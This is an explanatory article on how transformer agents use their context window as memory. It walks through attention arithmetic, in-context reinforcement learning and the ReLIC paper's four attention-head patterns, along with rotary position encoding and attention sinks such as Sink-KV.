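# Classifying attention heads in transformers that use their context window as memory

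## Attention, episodes and the context window as memory

A transformer is a neural network that represents each token in a sequence (a word, an image patch, or the record of one time step for an agent) as a vector of numbers and revises those vectors layer by layer. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and at every position each head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens available there. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with eight heads per layer. Language models use transformers, as do many agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward.

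Some of these agents get better at an unfamiliar task while the network's weights (the parameters set by training, not the attention weights) stay fixed. The context window, the sequence of tokens a transformer can read when it produces its next output, changes instead. It holds the record of the agent's earlier attempts, which can affect the present decision only through attention. One way to study how such an agent remembers is therefore to sort its attention heads by the part of the record they attend to.

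### One attention head, step by step

At each position the head multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that is doing the reading. The key determines which queries a token will match, and the value is what the token contributes if it does match. Stack the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, write $d$ for the number of entries in a key, and the head computes

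$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^{T}$ holds one dot product for every pair of positions, and a large dot product means a good match between query and key. These scores are divided by $\sqrt{d}$ to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients are tiny and learning stalls.

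Softmax turns the scores in each row into shares. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score of position $i$'s query against token $j$'s key. The division by the total is the whole reason that a head's weights at one position sum to 1. It also makes attention a fixed budget. A token can only gain weight at the expense of another, and the head cannot give zero to everything (which is where attention sinks come in, tokens or learned vectors that absorb the surplus).

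The sum runs only over $k \le i$ because of the causal mask. In training, the transformer processes a whole recorded sequence at once, including the future tokens, and a model that could read the next action would learn nothing from predicting it. The mask replaces every score for a later token with $-\infty$, and since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, those tokens get no weight.

In a small example with $d = 4$, three tokens have keys $k_1 = (1,0,1,0)$, $k_2 = (0,1,0,1)$ and $k_3 = (1,0,0,1)$, and the query at position 3 is $(2,0,2,0)$. Its dot products with the keys are 4, 0 and 2, and dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials of these are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing them by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Without the scaling, the first token's weight would be 0.87.

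Position 2, with the query $(0,2,0,0)$, has scaled scores of 0 and 1 for the two tokens it can attend to, which give weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If the mask had not excluded the third token, that token would have received a weight of 0.21. Position 1 can attend only to itself.

| Reading position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

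In the last step, the head takes a weighted average of the values. If the values are $v_1 = (10,0)$, $v_2 = (0,10)$ and $v_3 = (4,4)$, the head's output at position 3 is $0.67\,v_1 + 0.09\,v_2 + 0.24\,v_3$, or about $(7.6, 1.9)$, which is mostly the first token's content. Another learned matrix maps this output back to the size of the token's vector, and the layer adds the result to that vector, along with the outputs of all the other heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps as reading from earlier positions and writing to the current one.

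Attention weights don't reflect the size of the value vectors they multiply. If $v_2$ had been $(0,1000)$, the second token would have dominated the output despite its weight of only 0.09. A table of weights therefore shows where a head read, but is only a rough guide to how much each token contributed to the output.

The formula also doesn't account for token order, so shuffling the readable tokens leaves the average unchanged unless their vectors encode position. Transformers therefore add position information, and a head can then match on a token's position as well as its content.

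### Keys and values as a memory

Because of the mask, nothing that happens later can alter a token's key or value. The model can compute them once, store them, and use them at every later step. This store is the key-value cache. Irie, Yau and Gershman (2025), in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers*, write its update as plain appending:

$$K_t = K_{t-1} \oplus k_t, \qquad V_t = V_{t-1} \oplus v_t,$$

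where $\oplus$ puts the new vector next to the old ones. Nothing overwrites anything. At step $t$ the head compares the current query with all $t$ keys and returns the weighted average of all $t$ values.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare key-value memory to a book with an index. Readers use the index to find a subject, then read about it on the page. Similarly, keys are used to find stored information and values hold its content. Training shapes keys and values separately.

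This kind of memory is addressed by content. An attention head retrieves a stored item by the similarity between query and key, whether the item is three steps old or three thousand, while an ordinary computer program uses the item's slot number. Gershman and colleagues reserve the term "content addressability" for a narrower class of memories, in which the stored contents themselves serve as the addresses, but the looser usage is common for transformers. Unless one key matches far better than the rest, the head retrieves a blend of several records.

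A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a vector of fixed size, and at each step computes a new state $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ from the old one and the new input. For the network to use information from step 5 at step 500, that information has to be preserved through 495 updates, whereas an attention layer connects the two steps directly. A state of fixed size also cannot in general hold information that grows with the length of the sequence. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) cites a proof by Jelassi and colleagues that models with such a state cannot perform the copy task, in which a model has to reproduce its input.

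The more useful difference for studying what an agent remembers is that a transformer keeps past steps separate. *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) notes that fixed-size recurrent states do not preserve individually addressable representations of arbitrary past tokens. After three episodes, a recurrent state is a single vector that mixes information from all of them. A transformer's attention row, by contrast, has a separate number for each past step, so a researcher can look up the share of attention that step 212 received.

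Exact storage uses more memory with every step. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache of a small agent grows by 6 KB per step. Each step adds a key and a value in each of 3 layers, and each key or value has 256 numbers of 4 bytes, which makes 6,144 bytes in total. At ten steps a second, the cache reaches about 5 GB after a day. The paper's own design compresses older steps into a summary of fixed size and stays at 250 KB.

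An agent that keeps everything in memory may still use it poorly. Wang and colleagues ran trained agents for eight times the length of a training task, and performance deteriorated with growing memories but not with a fixed-size summary. They had designed the fixed-size summary method themselves, and they trained each agent from only three random seeds. Still, an agent can evidently fail to use a record that is present in its context, so one cannot infer what it remembers from the cache alone.

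### Episodes, trials and in-context reinforcement learning

An episode is one attempt at a task, from a start state to success, failure or a time limit. A trial is a series of episodes in the same environment. In a maze, for example, the walls and the key's location stay the same across episodes, while the agent returns to a start state each time. Usage varies. Wang and colleagues speak of an "outer task" made up of several attempts, and papers on bandit problems (repeated choices among slot machines) sometimes call a single pull a trial. In *ReLIC*, Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to find small objects in unfamiliar houses, over trials of more than 64,000 steps and at least 130 episodes, with every observation in one context. A head that spread its attention evenly over such a context would give each step a weight of about 0.000016.

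An agent doing in-context reinforcement learning improves at a task over successive episodes by conditioning on past observations, actions and rewards, without changing its weights. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that the agent draws its action from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_t, C_t)$, where $S_t$ is the current state, $C_t$ is the context, which grows from one episode to the next, and $\theta$ denotes the network's fixed weights.

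The idea goes back to *RL²*, in which Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network across many trials, keeping its hidden state between episodes and clearing it between trials. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the actions in saved learning histories of ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, with a context long enough to span several episodes. The transformer then improved by itself on new tasks. Moeini and colleagues credit the paper with coining the term "in-context reinforcement learning".

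An agent's better scores in later episodes can be explained in more than one way. Moeini and colleagues describe the common hypothesis that the network's forward pass (one run from input to output) implements some reinforcement learning algorithm. They also give a simpler explanation for the earlier agents, which did well only on tasks close to their training tasks. The network may identify which training task the current one resembles and act as if it were that task.

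Laskin and colleagues report a result that is hard to reconcile with the more modest explanation. They trained a transformer on bandit problems in which the odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time, and it still learned which arms gave more reward when they tested it with the bias reversed. The question is still open for language models. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that a model given its raw past attempts and rewards behaves more like one that copies examples than like a reinforcement learner.

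Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, avoid the dispute with an operational definition, which requires that the weights stay fixed at test time and that evidence in the context changes later decisions in a task-relevant way. This report uses the same definition. It leaves the mechanism open, which is a good reason to examine the model's internals.

### What a context with several episodes looks like

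The invented trial below is set in Dark Room, one of Laskin and colleagues' test environments. The agent starts in the centre of a 9 × 9 grid. It observes its own coordinates but not the goal, and learns where the goal is only when it reaches it and receives a reward of 1. Real episodes last 20 steps, but those in the example last three. Each token contains the last action, the resulting reward and the agent's current cell, a format that Moeini and colleagues list as one of the usual ones.

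| Position | Episode | Last action | Reward | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none (start) | – | (5,5) |
| 2 | 1 | left | 0 | (4,5) |
| 3 | 1 | up | 0 | (4,6) |
| 4 | 2 | none (start) | – | (5,5) |
| 5 | 2 | right | 0 | (6,5) |
| 6 | 2 | up | 1 | (6,6) |
| 7 | 3 | none (start) | – | (5,5) |
| 8 | 3 | right | 0 | (6,5) |

The agent must choose its next move at position 8, and the goal's location appears only in token 6. A head with most of its weight on token 6 retrieves that location from an earlier episode, while a head with its weight on tokens 7 and 8 carries only information about the current episode. Other heads might put their weight on the same tokens regardless of where episodes begin and end, or put it on a sink and carry no information from any of the eight tokens.

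The attention formula has no term for the episode boundary between positions 6 and 7. The head receives eight tokens and can distinguish episodes only to the extent that the tokens carry some trace of them. Duan and colleagues gave their network an explicit flag at the end of each episode. In Dark Room, the jump back to the centre is a clue that a new episode has begun. Elawady and colleagues shuffled the older episodes in the context after each training update, so a head in their agent could hardly rely on an old episode's position.

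Designers can also prevent heads from attending across episodes. The attention-based agents in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) cannot attend past an episode boundary, so none of their heads could attend to token 6.

Text contexts are laid out the same way, with many tokens per step. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had language models attempt a problem repeatedly. Before each new attempt, they put all the earlier answers in the prompt, each with its numerical score after the word "Reward".

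Attention weights are the first evidence about what a head reads, but researchers also often use ablation and linear probes. Ablation means disabling a component, or masking what it can read, and measuring what the model loses. A linear probe is a linear model trained to read a chosen variable, such as the position of the goal, from a network's internal activations. The two methods can disagree because a probe may recover information that the agent never uses. Wang and colleagues applied both to their summary memory. Probes recovered hidden facts about the task from the summary, and its benefit disappeared when they cleared it or blocked access to it.

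Given a trained agent and a record like the one above but longer, we can ask which parts of the record each head attends to and how to tell.

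## Four attention patterns found in a navigation agent

An appendix to *ReLIC* (Elawady et al., October 2024) examines the attention weights of a trained house-searching robot and names four patterns. Intra-episode heads attend to the current episode, inter-episode heads attend to earlier ones, episode-invariant heads attend to the same tokens throughout, and zero-attention heads attend to none of the input.

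The classification is brief, with four bullet points and a figure with one panel for each pattern. The code that Elawady and colleagues released doesn't extend it. The code's instructions cover training, evaluation and plotting success rates, but not sorting heads. *Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with ReLIC, uses the same training method and task, but to test a more compact kind of memory. The classification therefore has to be judged on the 2024 text.

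### The agent and its task

The task is called ExtObjNav, short for extended object navigation. In each episode, a simulated Fetch robot starts at a random spot in a house and is given a type of object to find, such as a bowl or an apple. The robot can move forward 0.25 metres, turn by 30 degrees, tilt its camera or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 2 metres of an object of the right type, with at least 10 pixels of the object in view, in no more than 500 steps.

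The house and the objects stay the same for the whole trial, while the target and the starting point change. Elawady and colleagues used 37 houses for training and 12 others for validation, and placed objects of 20 types at random on the furniture. Knowing how people usually furnish houses is therefore of limited help, and the agent has to find the target or remember having seen it.

Each time step becomes one token, which combines the camera image, the robot's odometry and the current target. The inputs that Elawady and colleagues list include neither the last action nor the reward, so these tokens differ from the Dark Room tokens above. An old token can still show that there was a bowl on a certain table, but the recorded position is harder to use, because the odometry measures displacement from the start of the episode and every episode starts somewhere else. Coordinates from episode 3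 are of little use in episode 9 unless the agent can relate the two starting points, presumably by recognising places.

The transformer has 32 heads, 8 in each of its 4 layers. Each token's vector has 256 numbers, so each head's queries and keys would have 32 numbers in the usual design. The policy has 4.5 million parameters, not counting a pretrained image encoder that stayed frozen during training. In each layer, a head can give weight to a learned attention sink instead of to the input.

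Elawady and colleagues trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that alternates between collecting the agent's own experience and updating the weights on it. The agent received a reward of 2 for success, a small penalty for every step and a bonus for getting closer to the nearest target object. Training ran for a billion steps and took 12 days on four graphics processors. The procedure does not specify which part of the context a head should attend to, so any specialisation in the heads came from training on the task.

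### Reading the attention maps

To see what the heads do, Elawady and colleagues let the agent loose in an unseen environment for 19 episodes, with a random target in each. That produced a sequence of 2,455 steps, or about 129 per episode. They then inspected the attention weights, which they call attention scores. (Their "scores" are the numbers after the softmax, not the raw dot products before it.)

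An attention map shows these weights as a grid, with a row for each reading position and a column for each token it could attend to. The causal mask leaves the upper right half empty. For 2,455 steps, the other half has about 3 million entries per head, or about 96 million across all 32 heads. That is too many to read one by one, but some regularities are easy to see in a picture.

The definitions imply what each pattern should look like on an attention map. An intra-episode head produces a row of triangles along the diagonal, one per episode, and leaves the area below them blank. An inter-episode head puts weight in that area. A head that always attends to the same few tokens produces vertical lines that cross the episode boundaries, and a zero-attention head leaves the map empty except for any column for the attention sink.

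The published maps show a sequence of 1,024 steps rather than all 2,455. That would be about eight episodes at the trial's average episode length, which is enough to show a pattern repeat. The maps are less informative about whether a head keeps to its pattern late in a long trial, when it has far more old tokens to attend to.

### What the labels mean

Elawady and colleagues define each pattern twice, once in the text of the appendix and once in the figure's caption. The two sets of definitions do not quite agree. In paraphrase, they are:

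| Pattern | Text | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-episode | Attends only to the current episode | Gives a high score to the current episode |
| Inter-episode | Accesses information from previous episodes | Gives a high score to the context, without being limited to the current episode |
| Episode-invariant | Attends to certain tokens that do not change when the episode changes | Attends to the same tokens regardless of the episode structure |
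| Zero attention | Has a score of 0 for every token | Gives its entire score to the sink |

The difference matters most for the first two rows. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the current episode and 0.1 to a single old token that shows the target object. It is an intra-episode head by the caption's definition, because the current episode has a high score, but an inter-episode head by the text's, because it does not attend *only* to the current episode. If the old token's value vector is large, the head's output may consist mostly of information from an earlier episode. The text's definition is better for identifying heads that could be carrying old information, and the caption's is better for describing where most of the weight lies.

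No head can literally meet the text's description of intra-episode heads, though, because the softmax gives some weight to every token the head can attend to. For the same reason, no head can score 0 on every token. In practice, "only" and "0" have to mean "below some tolerance", which Elawady and colleagues don't specify.

For zero attention the two definitions come to the same thing, since a sink that has all the weight leaves none for the tokens.

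The episode-invariant pattern is the hardest to define. The text most naturally means that a head stays on the same tokens as new episodes begin within a single trial. The caption's phrase about episode structure suggests a stronger property, that the head attends to the same tokens however the context is divided into episodes. One could test this by keeping the tokens fixed and moving the episode boundaries, but Elawady and colleagues report no such experiment. Their maps can show that a head stays on the same tokens during a trial, but that may have other causes. For example, a head that attends to the last sighting of a bowl will also stay on one token for several episodes if the targets happen to be bowls and the agent doesn't come across another one.

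### How a head can tell where an episode begins

A head can stay within the current episode only if its queries and keys distinguish current tokens from old ones. In this agent, the position encoding could provide that distinction. Most transformers number their tokens in one running count, but Elawady and colleagues encode both the index of each token's episode and the token's step within that episode. The step has a learned encoding, which normally means that training finds one vector for each step number, so step 40 of episode 3 and step 40 of episode 7 share a vector. The episode index has a rotary encoding.

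Rotary encoding acts on queries and keys before the head takes their dot product. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs rotate at different speeds. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) gives the angle per unit of position as

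$$\theta_\ell = b^{-2\ell/d}, \qquad \ell = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key and $b$ is a constant called the base. The first pair turns by one radian per unit and the last ones hardly turn at all.

Now write the $\ell$-th pair of the query as a complex number $q_\ell$ and that of the key as $k_\ell$. If the query is at position $m$ and the key at position $n$, the rotation multiplies them by $e^{im\theta_\ell}$ and $e^{in\theta_\ell}$. The dot product of two points in a plane is the real part of one complex number times the conjugate of the other, so this pair adds

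$$\mathrm{Re}\left[q_\ell e^{im\theta_\ell}\,\overline{k_\ell e^{in\theta_\ell}}\right] = \mathrm{Re}\left[q_\ell \overline{k_\ell}\, e^{i(m-n)\theta_\ell}\right]$$

to the score. The positions $m$ and $n$ have dropped out except for their difference. *Large Language Models* (2026) writes the rotary score in a similar complex form, and EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings* puts the reason in words: moving the query and the key by the same amount rotates both by the same angle, so the angle between them stays as it was. A model can therefore attend according to the distance between tokens, as *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

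What counts as distance depends on what one feeds into the rotation. With a running count it is a number of tokens. If the position is the episode index, as in ReLIC, it is a number of episodes. Let $E_t$ be the episode that step $t$ belongs to. The scaled score of the query at step $t$ against the key at step $u$ is then

$$s_{tu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{\ell} \mathrm{Re}\left[q_{t,\ell}\, \overline{k_{u,\ell}}\, e^{i(E_t - E_u)\theta_\ell}\right].$$

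The rotation affects the score when two steps are in different episodes, but not when they are in the same episode, because then $E_t - E_u = 0$ and the exponential is 1.

It follows that an intra-episode head could work from position alone. This is an inference from the architecture. Elawady and colleagues list the two encodings in a table of settings and do not connect them with the head types. To see how it could work, suppose that a head's queries and keys, before rotation, are the same for every token, which is possible if all the token vectors have some component in common. Suppose also that query and key point in the same direction in the three fastest pairs and are zero in the rest. With 32 numbers per head and a base of 10,000 (a common choice, though the settings for ReLIC don't include the base), those pairs turn by 1, 0.56 and 0.32 radians per episode. Each then contributes the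 cosine of its total angle, times a constant:

| Episodes back | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 2.34 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.96 | −0.97 | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.89 | −0.79 | 0.94 |

The sum is largest for the current episode. A head that used only the first pair would score the episode six back almost as high, since six radians is nearly a full turn, but the other two pairs cancel that match.

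If the constant is 10, a token in the current episode has a score of 30 and one in the previous episode 23.4, so the softmax gives the first about 760 times the weight of the second. At step 60 of an episode that follows one of 129 steps, the whole previous episode would get about 0.3% of the weight. The head would not need the images or the target to do this. At the first step of the new episode, however, the current episode has only one token, and the previous one would get about 15%. An intra-episode head of this kind would therefore put noticeable weight on the previous episode for a step or two after each boundary, unless its scores were further apart or the sink took up that weight.

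The same encoding also allows heads to ignore episode boundaries. In the seven slowest of the 16 pairs, the cosine stays above 0.99 even at a distance of 18 episodes, the largest possible in a 19-episode trial. A head that uses only those pairs for its queries and keys can match on content, such as a bowl in the image, almost as if there were no episode index. A head could also favour episodes at a particular distance, but older episodes were shuffled during training, so this agent had little to gain from learning to do so.

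A head could also use clues other than position to tell episodes apart. The odometry resets and the camera view jumps at the start of each episode, and every token in an episode carries the same target. A head could stay mostly within the current episode by attending to tokens with the current target. But targets recur, so it would also attend to earlier episodes with the same target, unlike a head that relies on the episode index. If all 20 object types are equally likely, there is a 60% chance that the target of the 19th episode was also the target in at least one of the previous 18. A more direct test would be to change only the episode indices in the context. If the attention follows the new indices, the head relies on them. If the attention doesn't change at all, the head is episode-invariant in the stronger sense, at least as far as the index is concerned. Elawady and colleagues report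 neither test.

### Why one head can fit several labels

The four labels describe three properties, so a head can have more than one label. "Intra-episode" and "inter-episode" describe where the attention weight falls, "episode-invariant" describes whether the division into episodes makes a difference, and "zero attention" describes whether the input gets any weight.

A head that always puts all of its weight on the first token of the trial is episode-invariant by either definition. From the second episode on, that token belongs to an earlier episode, so the head is also an inter-episode head by the text's definition. In the Dark Room example, such a head would attend from position 8 to token 1, which contains nothing about the goal. Attention to an earlier episode therefore does not by itself show that the agent remembers anything useful from it.

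A head that always attends to the previous step causes the opposite confusion. It ignores episode boundaries, but the previous step nearly always belongs to the current episode. In a trial of 19 episodes, the head crosses a boundary at only 18 of the 2,455 steps (0.7%), so on a map with thousands of rows it would look like an intra-episode head. Telling them apart would require checking the first step of each episode, where the previous-step head attends to the end of the previous episode and a true intra-episode head does not.

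A head's attention pattern can also change during a trial. Elawady and colleagues describe a zero-attention head that gave all its weight to the sink during the first episode but later shifted its attention to the input. Even a head that specialises in old information has to attend to the current episode or the sink during the first episode, because there are no earlier episodes. A label therefore applies to a head over some stretch of a trial, and labelling the head as a whole requires deciding which rows of the attention map to include.

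The four patterns may not cover all 32 heads. Elawady and colleagues do not report how many heads fit each pattern, which layers they are in, or whether some fit none. They also set no numerical threshold, so two people looking at the same maps could count differently. The four panels are clear evidence that heads in this agent differ, but weak evidence of how common each type is. Sorting heads by eye is still useful for suggesting what to measure.

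The maps also come from one trained policy on one task. The same paper includes smaller, 2-layer agents for Dark Room and a simple 3D environment, but does not classify their heads. Retraining the navigation agent from another random seed might produce a different mix of attention patterns, and attending to earlier episodes would not help in a task where nothing carries over between them.

*Memo* shows that the labels depend closely on how the context is built. Gupta and colleagues had their agent condense every 256 steps into 32 summary tokens, after which it could no longer attend to the original observations. At the average episode length in the ReLIC trial, 256 steps would cover about two episodes. A summary token can then combine information from the current episode and the previous one, so a head that attends to it is neither clearly intra-episode nor clearly inter-episode.

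ReLIC has a milder version of this problem. In the first layer, a token's vector describes only its own time step, but by the second layer it also contains whatever the first layer's heads added. If one of those heads retrieved the location of a bowl from episode 2 and wrote it to the current token, a head in the third layer could read that location without attending to anything outside the current episode. That head would look like an intra-episode head from its attention weights, even though the location came from an earlier episode.

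Besides examining the attention maps, Elawady and colleagues ran two experiments. They switched the target at the last step of a trial to see whether attention moved to sightings of the new object, and they trained a version of the agent with a mask that confined every head to the current episode. The mask tests inter-episode attention as a whole. They report no experiment that disables a single head or all the heads of one type, so the classification doesn't show which of the 32 heads the agent needs.

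## How a head can attend to nothing

The transformer that Vaswani and colleagues designed cannot have a zero-attention head, because the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token contains anything useful. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the weights, because the subtracted number cancels in the division. Three scores of −50 therefore give each token a third of the weight, just as three scores of 0 do. *Attention Is Off By One* (Miller, 2023) gives the limiting case, in which all $k$ scores fall towards $-\infty$ and each weight stays at $1/k$.

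Elawady and colleagues argue that this is especially harmful while an agent explores. Suppose a head retrieves sightings of the target, but the robot has passed only bare walls and empty tables. The head still outputs a weighted average of the value vectors from those steps, and the layer adds it to the current token. Later layers could learn to allow for a constant average, but this one varies with what the robot has passed, so it acts as noise.

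The noise should be worst early in a trial. If the value vectors were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each entry, an even average of $n$ of them would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ per entry. That is 1 at the first step, 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.03 after 1,000. Camera images from neighbouring steps are similar, so the noise would probably shrink more slowly in practice.

### Softmax-one, sink tokens and Sink-KV

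Miller's remedy is to add 1 to the denominator:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights now sum to less than 1, and they all approach 0 if every score is very negative. The ratio of one token's weight to another's doesn't change. Miller's essay, an opinion piece without experiments, proposes this change to make language models easier to compress by removing a cause of extreme values inside them. He points out that the extra 1 has the same effect as an additional token with a score of 0 (since $e^0 = 1$) and a value vector of zeros.

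*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" and proposed a sink token, a learned token at the start of every training sequence. It passes through the network like any other token, so its keys and values in all the layers derive from a single learned vector.

Sink-KV, the method in ReLIC, skips the token and puts a learned key $k_0$ and a learned value $v_0$ directly in front of the keys and values in each layer. For a query $q$, the head's output becomes

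$$o = \frac{e^{s_0}v_0 + \sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{e^{s_0} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_0 = \frac{q \cdot k_0}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where the sums run over the input tokens. If $k_0$ is zero, then $s_0 = 0$ and the sink adds exactly 1 to the denominator. If $v_0$ is zero as well, the sink adds nothing to the numerator, and the formula is softmax-one. Sink-KV can also imitate a sink token. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the first one, so a sink token's key and value in each layer are constants, and Sink-KV could learn the same constants.

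Now suppose that only $v_0$ is zero, and write $a_0$ for the sink's weight. The output is then

$$o = (1-a_0)\,\bar{o},$$

where $\bar{o}$ is what an ordinary softmax would have produced from the same tokens. The factor $1-a_0$ works like a volume control. When the sink has all the weight, the output is exactly zero. (With finite scores $a_0$ only approaches 1, but a computer rounds it to 1 once the remainder is small enough.)

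| Design | Sink's key | Sink's value | Output if the sink has all the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sink token | from one learned token | from the same token | the sink's value |
| Sink-KV | learned in each layer | learned in each layer | the sink's value |
| Sink-KV, value fixed at 0 | learned in each layer | 0 | 0 |

With a learned value, a head can ignore the whole context and still add a constant vector to the current token. Elawady and colleagues fixed the value at zero in their main agent, so its zero-attention heads add nothing. They kept the learned key, which makes the sink's score depend on the query. The head can therefore raise or lower that score according to what the current token contains, whereas with softmax-one it has to change the scores of all the other tokens. A full Sink-KV adds only 2,048 parameters to this agent, or 0.046% of its total, and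 fixing the value at zero halves that.

### How context length weakens a sink

A sink competes with all the input tokens together, so its share depends on how many there are. Suppose that every input token has a score of 0 and the sink has a score of 10. With 1,000 input tokens, the sink's weight is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+1000} = \frac{22{,}026}{23{,}026} \approx 0.957.$$

With 64,000 input tokens, about as many as in ReLIC's longest trials, it is only 0.256. The head has gone from nearly off to mostly on, even though the scores have not changed.

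| Input tokens | Weight on the sink | Weight on all inputs together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.043 |
| 4,096 | 0.843 | 0.157 |
| 64,000 | 0.256 | 0.744 |

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, give the general rule:

$$1-a_0 = \sigma\Big(\ln \sum_j e^{s_j} - s_0\Big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. For $n$ input tokens with a score of 0, the logarithm is just $\ln n$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 11.1 for 64,000. The sink has more than half of the weight only if its score exceeds that number. To get back to 0.957 at 64,000 tokens, it would need a score of about 14.2. Under softmax-one the sink's score stays at 0, so the head would have to push all 64,000 input scores down to −14.2.

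Such a head is off until the context contains a match for its query, but a single good match can overcome the sink. If one of the 1,000 input tokens has a score of 12 instead of 0, it receives 88% of the weight and the sink's share falls to 12%.

The table shows that a fixed threshold can classify the same head differently at different context lengths. A rule that calls a head "zero attention" when the sink has at least 95% of its weight would apply to this head at 1,000 tokens but not at 4,096, even though the head is not retrieving anything new. The sink's loss of weight does not necessarily ruin the model's behaviour. Elawady and colleagues took an agent trained on contexts of about 4,000 steps and tested it on a context of 32,000, and its success rate stayed above 50% after the first 20 episodes. Either its sinks had a wider margin than in this example, or it could tolerate some noise.

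### Training with and without a sink

To test whether the sink matters, Elawady and colleagues trained versions of their agent in ReplicaCAD, a set of smaller simulated homes where training is faster and the task is easier. With Sink-KV, the agent succeeded 90% of the time after 200 million steps. Without any sink, its success rate was below 40% after 200 million steps and 64% after 300 million. With a sink token, training was unstable, and the success rate was 40% after 200 million steps and 80% after 300 million. Softmax-one did about as well as Sink-KV, as did versions that fixed only the key or only the value at zero.

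Softmax-one has no learned key or value and only gives a head the option of reading less, so its success suggests that the learned key and value did not make the difference. The sink token also gives a head somewhere to put surplus weight, but it is harmless only once the network has learned to attend to it and to keep its value small. This may be why the sink token did worse here. Fu and colleagues explain unsteady training in ordinary language models in a similar way.

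These figures measure how fast the agents learned in the time allowed, so the agent without a sink might have caught up eventually. They also don't isolate the effect of the noise an agent picks up while exploring, since a sink could help training for other reasons. The results on smaller tasks fit the noise explanation only loosely. An agent has to explore in both Miniworld and the Dark Room grid, but the sink mattered much more in Miniworld, where the agent sees images. Elawady and colleagues conclude that sinks matter more when observations are rich.

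### A head that switches on after the first episode

Attention maps in the same appendix show how heads use the sink over about 1,000 steps. Some heads give it all their attention weight, some give it none, and in others its share varies over time. The last group includes the head mentioned earlier, which was off in the first episode and later moved its attention to the input tokens.

This seems to be an inter-episode head, with the sink keeping it from adding noise until there is an earlier episode to attend to. However, Elawady and colleagues do not say which input tokens it attended to later, and the growing context could also have caused the shift, because a sink with a fixed score loses weight as tokens are added. If the sink had 95% of the weight at step 129 (an average episode's length in their recorded trial) and all scores stayed the same, it would have 71% at step 1,024. A growing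 context could therefore explain a partial shift, but not a complete one.

How the head switches on could distinguish the explanations. Dilution would produce a smooth drift, with the freed weight spread evenly over the tokens. A head that relies on the episode index should change abruptly at an episode boundary, and one that responds to a particular object should change when that object appears, even mid-episode.

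A single label for the whole trial would misdescribe this head. Averaging over all 19 episodes would mostly hide that the head was off in the first, which contributes only about 5% of the steps. A label for such a head should include a time, such as "zero attention in episode 1". Some retrieval heads in language models change even more often, switching from one step to the next.

### Sinks that language models form on their own

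Most language models have no built-in sink, but they develop one in training, usually at the first token. Xiao and colleagues discovered how much models depend on this sink when they tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 (lower perplexity means better prediction). Keeping the first four tokens of the text and the latest 1,020 instead reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

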